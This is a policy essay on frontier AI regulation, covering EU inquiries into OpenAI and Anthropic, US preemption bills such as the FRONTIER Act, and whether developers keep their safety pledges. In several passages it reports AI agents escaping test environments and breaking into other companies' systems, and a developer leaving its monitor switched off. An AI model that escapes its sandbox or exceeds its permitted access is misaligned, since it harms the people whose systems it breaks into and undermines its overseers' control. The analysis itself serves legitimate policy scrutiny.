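Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a 14 October Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say October, but Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that her staff had sent specific questions the previous Friday. They asked how many incidents there had been, which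 had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

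Any case could take years. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and draft procedural rules from October would let each of six investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Formal proceedings could also add to tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

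### Why put the duty before the plan?

The best argument for the European design is that a developer can't reduce its legal obligations by writing a weak plan and following it. Its lawyers therefore have less reason to remove anything precise from the plan. A precise plan can even help the company, because it is evidence that the company takes its duty seriously.

The design also leaves most technical detail out of the Act. If researchers find a better way to test for loss of control, drafters can change the code without waiting for the European Parliament and national governments to amend the Act. The drawback is that companies can contest the authority of a code they never agreed to, as Meta has.

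Officials also receive information that a company might never publish. A developer can explain in a confidential report exactly how testers got past its safeguards, which would be reckless to disclose publicly. Officials can then compare several companies' unredacted reports and see which one accepts risks that the others refuse.

All of this depends on the AI Office having people who can read the reports critically. It has a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 outside experts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Bengio sits on the panel, so one of the people who shaped the code now advises on enforcing it. His membership brings expertise, but the panel will need other members willing to say when the code is wrong.

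### Does the Act cover tests and internal use?

The companies' most immediate complaint is legal uncertainty. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two provisions that exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, legal experts are questioning how far the Commission's powers extend, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

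A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation would cover the incidents, but it makes little sense as a safety rule, because a company would have no duty to build a secure test environment until a model had already broken out of it.

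Bloomberg's sources describe a better theory, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory fits the wording of Article 55, which covers risks stemming from a model's *development*, but it must also overcome the research exemption. That would be much easier if the models involved were already on the market, because the exemption covers only work done before then. The Commission's question about which models caused the incidents is therefore important.

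Internal use raises a similar problem. A Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. Fennimore would have a weak case for falling outside it if some of its 800 engineers worked in Dublin. If they all worked in California and the company never sold the model in Europe, it could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

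Defenders of the Act can say that every broad law is uncertain until someone enforces it, and that formal proceedings would let the courts settle these questions. A company that reasonably misread an unsettled provision could also argue that it was not negligent. These arguments are fair for fines but less satisfactory for prevention, because a developer deciding how securely to run next month's tests can't wait for a judgment. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by stating that the duty to assess and contain risk begins when a company starts training a systemic-risk model.

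### Is the burden too heavy?

A provider in the EU must consider more kinds of harm and report a wider range of incidents than an American state law requires. It must also write a long report on each new model, find outside evaluators and answer officials' questions. As training gets cheaper, this burden will fall on more companies with models well behind the frontier, because the computing threshold is only 10^25 operations and the Act has no exemption for low revenue.

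The code reduces this burden for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed, which need no new outside evaluation or published summary. Companies behind the frontier should benefit most, if they can get enough information about a comparable model to make the case. The Commission can also raise the threshold, or accept a company's argument that its model is an exception. For the largest developers, the expensive parts of complying are testing and safeguards, much of which they say they do anyway. They have a stronger complaint about time, because Virkkunen wants outside evaluators to have enough of it, and a company under pressure from a rival may not want to give it to them. She regards that pressure as a danger because it tempts companies to release products they haven't tested enough.

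### Is too much of it secret?

EU citizens have no right to read an AI developer's full safety plan or to know whether the developer has reported an incident. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received its first requests. If officials accept a weak justification for releasing a model, outside researchers may never see that justification and so can't object to it.

The usual reply is that officials can read the plans more critically than the public, and that companies will tell them more in confidence. This is a convincing reason to keep back details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but it doesn't justify letting a company withhold a summary of its general plan when California requires companies to publish the plan itself and lets them redact such details.

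Recent events also suggest that officials need the public's help. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Journalists, researchers and the victims of a break-in can tell officials what a company missed or left out, and they could do this better if they could read what the company had promised.

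## Whether a federal law should replace state laws or set a minimum

The EU's AI Act applies in every member state. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier safety plans, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Members of Congress who want a federal law disagree about how it should affect the state laws.

A federal law could replace state laws, so that developers deal only with federal rules, or it could set a minimum, which displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit would no longer matter under either approach. If another state required a report within 24 hours, a replacement law would cancel that requirement, while a federal minimum would let it stand.

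### From a moratorium to a bargain

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation through a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

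Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous". An executive order can't invalidate a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to do that.

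On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" (quoted in Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, 2026). Senator Brian Schatz and five other Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop President Trump's executive order on AI from taking effect. Schatz agreed that Congress had a responsibility to legislate, but he didn't want states punished for acting first.

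The administration also pressured a Republican state. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

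On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. States would stop regulating the development of AI models for three years, and in exchange developers would take on federal safety duties. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to work with. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

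### The case for replacement

A developer trains one model and sells it across the country. If California changes how the developer must test that model, the change also affects customers in Ohio, who can't vote in California. If Texas then demanded something incompatible, the developer couldn't easily train a separate model for each state. Americans usually expect Congress to settle such disputes because it is the only legislature they all elect.

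The federal government also has most of the relevant expertise. Bullock, of LawAI, argues that AI may have grave consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation would then fall to the federal government, which has far more staff and money than any state and is the only body that can run high-stakes security projects. An agency can't develop the necessary skills in a few months, so he wants Congress to start building one now.

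Bullock gives Illinois's audits as an example of what states struggle to do. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. The developer pays the auditor, so auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of careless ones. He also points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

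These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but they don't show that it should replace state laws. A federal agency could license auditors while California continued to enforce SB 53. Supporters of replacement therefore need another argument, and the technology industry offers one about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

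That estimate has very little bearing on safety plans. About $561 billion of it, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws must concern other uses of AI, since only California and New York passed laws on frontier safety plans that year. Removing state duties on a handful of very large developers would hardly make a hospital or bank adopt AI sooner.

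The political argument for replacement is better. Industry and many Republicans want a single national rulebook, so a law that provides one may be the only federal law on frontier safety that can pass. Someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophes could reasonably give up three state laws that let developers choose their own safeguards for a chance at licensed auditors and a federal power to stop a dangerous model. The trade is good only if the federal duties are strong and officials enforce them.

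### The case for a minimum

Much of the federal text comes from the states. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill also requires an annual audit on terms very close to Illinois's, including the rules on financial interests and note-taking. If Congress had banned state AI laws in July 2025, it would have had none of these state provisions to copy.

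Congress is also slow. The sponsors of the June draft divided most of it into 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". A replacement law would stop states from responding to new dangers while Congress worked out its own response, whereas under a federal minimum a state could respond within its next legislative session.

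A federal law can also prove weak if the agency running it writes weak rules. The Commerce Department would run the regime that Obernolte and Trahan propose, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If Lutnick wrote weak rules, New York's new office could continue its work as long as state laws remained, but without those laws no other regulator could impose stronger rules. Keeping state laws would be a useful protection under later presidents of either party too.

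Supporters of a minimum often add that states can test ideas for everyone else. States can show that a rule is workable more easily than they can show that it prevents harm. Illinois can find out whether enough qualified auditors exist, and New York can find out whether fees from developers will pay for a competent office. But nobody can compare a strict state with a lenient one to see which has safer AI, because the same few companies supply the same models to both.

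For the industry, the problem with a federal minimum is that each state could still add duties, so developers wouldn't have a single set of rules. A large state could in effect set the rule for the whole country. California, for example, could revive SB 1047, and few developers would leave the California market to avoid it. Defenders of a minimum can answer that a developer can usually satisfy several laws by following the strictest, and that Congress could override state duties that truly conflict with federal ones. That addresses incompatible rules, but it won't satisfy a company that objects to the strict rule itself.

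### Why LawAI opposed the best draft so far

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good. He liked its federal provisions, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and allowed the Commerce Department to set a minimum quality for the plans. They would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the job of licensing auditors. He also found gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers and no clear penalty for a developer that ignored its auditor's advice.

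His main objection was to the preemption clause, which would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development to include setting a model's training goals, training it, and testing it before release. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how judges would read it.

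Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be struck down if developers could obey it only by training their models differently.

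On this reading, the draft would have displaced state laws on much more than safety plans. Bullock thought these would almost certainly include a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office itself named two more, California's AB 2013 on disclosing training data and parts of SB 942 on labelling AI-generated content. People who cared about children's safety would have lost state protections in exchange for federal rules on a different subject. Bullock thought this made the bargain bad politics as well as bad policy.

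He worried even more about laws that states had not yet passed. As models become more dangerous, states will probably adopt rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that looked unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have blocked them. He feared that it might lock in an inadequate framework "indefinitely". That word overstates the risk a little, because the ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, but three years is a long time in frontier AI.

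The Washington Examiner reported that the draft also faced opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". A Democratic commission in the House said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

Bullock still wanted Congress to pass a law, because he thought the executive branch would otherwise go on improvising. On 12 June, for example, the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. He would accept what he called "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state duties on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal duties on the same subjects.

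### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill that came close to that idea, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three of the six sponsors were Republicans and three were Democrats. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors' text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive developers' reports.

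#### Who must do what

The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
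| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment |

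The spending test covers some companies that California exempts from writing a safety plan. A company with $100 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have to write one under the federal bill, but not under SB 53. A company that spent $10 billion and had no sales would still be exempt, because each of the upper tiers also requires revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, but only Congress could lower them.

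#### Safety plans

A federal safety plan covers mostly the same topics as a plan under California's law. The main difference is that the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days and review them every year. A federal rule could stop Fennimore from falling back on vague wording about monitoring by requiring every plan to say exactly when monitoring is compulsory. But an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could set very low requirements.

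The penalty for breaking the plan would be higher than under California's law. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation. Fennimore left its monitor off for about a month, so it could owe roughly $30 million. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to follow its plan.

#### Licensed auditors

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its plan. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. These organizations would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. They would cover models never released outside the company.

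The bill defines safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This can be a weaker test than reasonable care. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion, and a monitoring system costing $100 million would cut that loss to $1 billion. A court applying Judge Hand's formula would require the monitoring because it saves far more than it costs. Under the bill, the model would pass without the monitoring because its benefits already exceed the $5 billion expected loss.

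The bill also leaves unclear what happens when a verification organization finds the safeguards inadequate. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, the organization gives its opinion within another seven, and the Under Secretary receives both. This part of the bill requires an assessment of the safeguards but does not directly order the developer to follow the organization's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap.

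Two other details could weaken the scheme. The duty to hire a verification organization starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone the duty indefinitely. The bill also protects licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. This may persuade more organizations to seek a licence, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing it.

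#### Incidents and emergency orders

A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believed one had happened. The list of incidents is better than California's because it includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, whether or not anybody is hurt. An agent that escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, would probably qualify, though the bill doesn't define loss of control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft, also listed any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, but the sponsors dropped that category.

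The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and, once the order was final, go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

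The federal government could not restrict a model for this reason in any other way. An official who feared an imminent catastrophe in June 2026 would therefore have had to produce findings and face a hearing. The government might avoid these steps by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### What the bill would do to state laws

The sponsors filed much of the June draft as separate bills, but the preemption clause is in the FRONTIER Act itself. Under Section 9(b), "no State or political subdivision of a State may adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The three covered areas are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one has no expiry date.

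States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This version is much closer to one-to-one preemption than the June draft, but the text has several problems.

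The act's ban on state duties has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. Large developers, however, would have up to a year to publish their federal plans. During that year, a company like Fennimore might have no enforceable duty to keep a plan.

The word "new" is ambiguous. To defend SB 53, California would certainly argue that the law already exists and so imposes nothing new. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them counts against that argument, as does the sponsors' summary.

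None of the three areas clearly includes a duty to *follow* a safety plan or to have adequate safeguards. Read literally, the bill would stop California from requiring developers to disclose their safety practices but might let it use the stronger power of requiring reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have done. Developers would reply that judges can strike down a state law that obstructs a federal scheme even if no clause in the federal law mentions it. They could also point out that the exception for laws about AI use applies only to laws that put no duties on developers over training or release. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence stating which result they want.

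The clause on incident reporting is also broader than the federal duty, because it covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only frontier models. A state that required the maker of a small medical model to report safety failures might lose that rule without a federal one to replace it.

ARI, the advocacy group that wants government-set safety standards, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the preemption clause and to the lack of any protected way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had at least protected employees who reported a breach of federal law. California's protections might survive, since they don't fit neatly into the three areas, but an employee in a state without such protections would take a greater risk by reporting a violation.

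States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal act. This partly addresses the concern that a lax administration would ignore violations. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or suspend the state's case, so an administration friendly to a developer could in theory sue first and settle cheaply.

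### The November proposals

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and her office said the bill's text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision replaces the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

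On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support is notable because the White House had helped to stop Utah's own bill nine months earlier.

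Anthropic's June proposal falls between the two approaches, because states would lose only the functions that Congress took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. This is close to the reasoning behind the July version of the FRONTIER Act. In his November essay, Amodei wanted to leave states free to go further in most areas. That sounds like a move towards a federal minimum, but he may not have meant "most" to include testing for catastrophic risk. Anthropic could clear this up by saying whether it supports Trahan's revision.

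| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | States could not enforce AI-specific laws for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | States could not specifically regulate model development for three years | Publish plans, report incidents, accept licensed auditors |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Federal law would override them only for functions that Congress takes over | Pass tests before release |
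| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States could not impose duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Much the same as in the June draft, and obey emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More protective laws would survive | Report more incidents; disclose and audit recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States could adopt stronger protections | Publish plans, report incidents, obey emergency orders |

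A federal minimum needs a way to decide which state laws are more protective. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, the same as the July bill, but its list of incidents may differ. Illinois protects whistleblowers, which the July bill doesn't do. If judges compared whole statutes, one weak provision might get an otherwise strict law preempted. Comparing duty by duty would be better, because a state would keep each rule that required more of developers than the federal one. Without the text of Trahan's revision, nobody outside her office can tell which method she has chosen.

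### What can pass

Any version of the FRONTIER Act that doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the various AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. Trahan's revision has made agreement on the July text much less likely, and she can expect a friendlier House if she waits.

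Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, so they could pass a federal minimum there without Republican help. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which opponents can use to block most bills. Wide support in the House doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass the Senate. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on data centres' electricity costs, and senators then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

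Some Republicans want federal safety rules. Maloy is one, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. In the Senate, Chuck Grassley has sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The 99–1 vote shows that Republican senators wouldn't insist on a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, but it doesn't show that four of them would vote for a federal minimum.

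Trump could also veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, which would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. A federal minimum would impose new duties on developers without creating the uniform national rules that Trump asked for in March, so a veto is a serious possibility. He would prefer a bill that replaced state laws, but Democrats now have less reason to offer one.

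States can keep legislating in the meantime. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. Each new state law would make the industry more eager for a federal deal, and might persuade it to accept a federal minimum that overrode only the state rules that companies found hardest to follow together.

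## Whether developers keep to their plans without a law

A legal duty to follow a safety plan adds little if developers already do what they promise. The Trump administration expects companies to police themselves reasonably well, while supporters of laws like SB 53 expect some of them to cut corners when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so both expectations can be checked against their record.

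### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made commitments to the Biden White House on eight subjects. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights from theft. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same subjects, but the White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

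In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies against them. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

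The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Frontier safety laws are mainly aimed at the largest developers, which did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for these developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

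Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is similar to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. They scored second lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent.

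A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and, for good security reasons, say nothing about it, so the 17 per cent is a poor measure of how secure the weights were. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

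Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether a company did something because it had promised to, since most developers would have tested their models and published some results anyway. The study therefore supports a duty to disclose better than it supports a claim that companies cheat. For many of the promises, an outsider who read hundreds of company documents still couldn't establish two years later whether the companies had kept them.

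### The Seoul deadline

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had to produce a safety plan before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, a promise that is much easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had a plan by September 2024 and another 13 that had promised one.

If every company had kept its promise, at least 17 would have had plans by the Paris summit. METR's December 2025 list has 12. By that count, at most eight of the 13 had published a plan ten months after the deadline, and fewer may have met it. The count depends partly on what qualifies as a plan. METR's list includes the largest American developers, so the missing plans matter less for a law like SB 53 than the total suggests. Still, several companies apparently didn't publish a plan, which is about the easiest safety promise to keep.

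### Promises too vague to break

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the commitments in the 12 published plans in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's plan scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the plans on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

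The scores are low partly because the plans were judged by the standards of fields such as aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. The scores also cover the written plans, not the companies' behaviour, so a company with a thin plan might be careful in practice. But the study helps explain why proven breaches are rare. Most plans use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on the role of internal audit.

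A developer whose plan says it "may consider" pausing can carry on without breaking the plan. The small number of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that developers behave well, though it would be stronger if the plans contained more promises that a company could clearly break.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had one such promise in place until February 2026. Its policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. It required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. These safeguards include strong protection against misuse and against thieves who don't work for a state.

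Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The company could first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. If another model in training turned out to be as capable, the policy stated, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

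A footnote in Anthropic's plan weakened all of these commitments by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and push the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general pledge but kept a duty to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

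| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic has | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Same as above | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
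| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Same as above | Delay until it matches them |
| A careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the risk and press for regulation | No duty to delay |

The last situation matters most because Anthropic thinks it is likely. The company argued that if it stopped while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

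Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced the change. The first was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The second was that it doubted one company could build the safeguards that later levels would require. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

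Critics mostly treated the change as a matter of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and his summary was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. He reported that some people had stopped giving developers' safety commitments any weight.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think that dropping its pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have caused a scandal. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own plans and cite Anthropic as an excuse. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they conclude that an honest plan is better than a promise the company won't keep.

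Williams and Freund also credit Anthropic for now publishing a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some used only inside the company, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. This is a fair defence of the new policy but not of voluntary promises, because many people had understood the pledge as binding and, by their account, Anthropic failed to correct them.

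### OpenAI, Google and the careless rival

OpenAI made a related change in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk was rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without adequate ones. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint does little to reduce a risk that another company's model already poses.

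The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework and left it to other policies, such as the company's usage rules. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed still requires it to assess large-scale manipulation, so its commitment in the EU remained after it changed its own framework.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's plan presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers had them.

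Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry. If one developer drops a safeguard to save money, a second may decide that keeping it prevents little extra harm, and drop it too. A third can then point to two rivals without it. Each decision seems to add little to the existing danger, but together they leave no developer with the safeguard. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it.

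ARI goes further and claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years, but it doesn't name the cases. The published revisions are fairly good evidence that at least Anthropic and OpenAI have walked back commitments, but they don't show that any company secretly evaded one.

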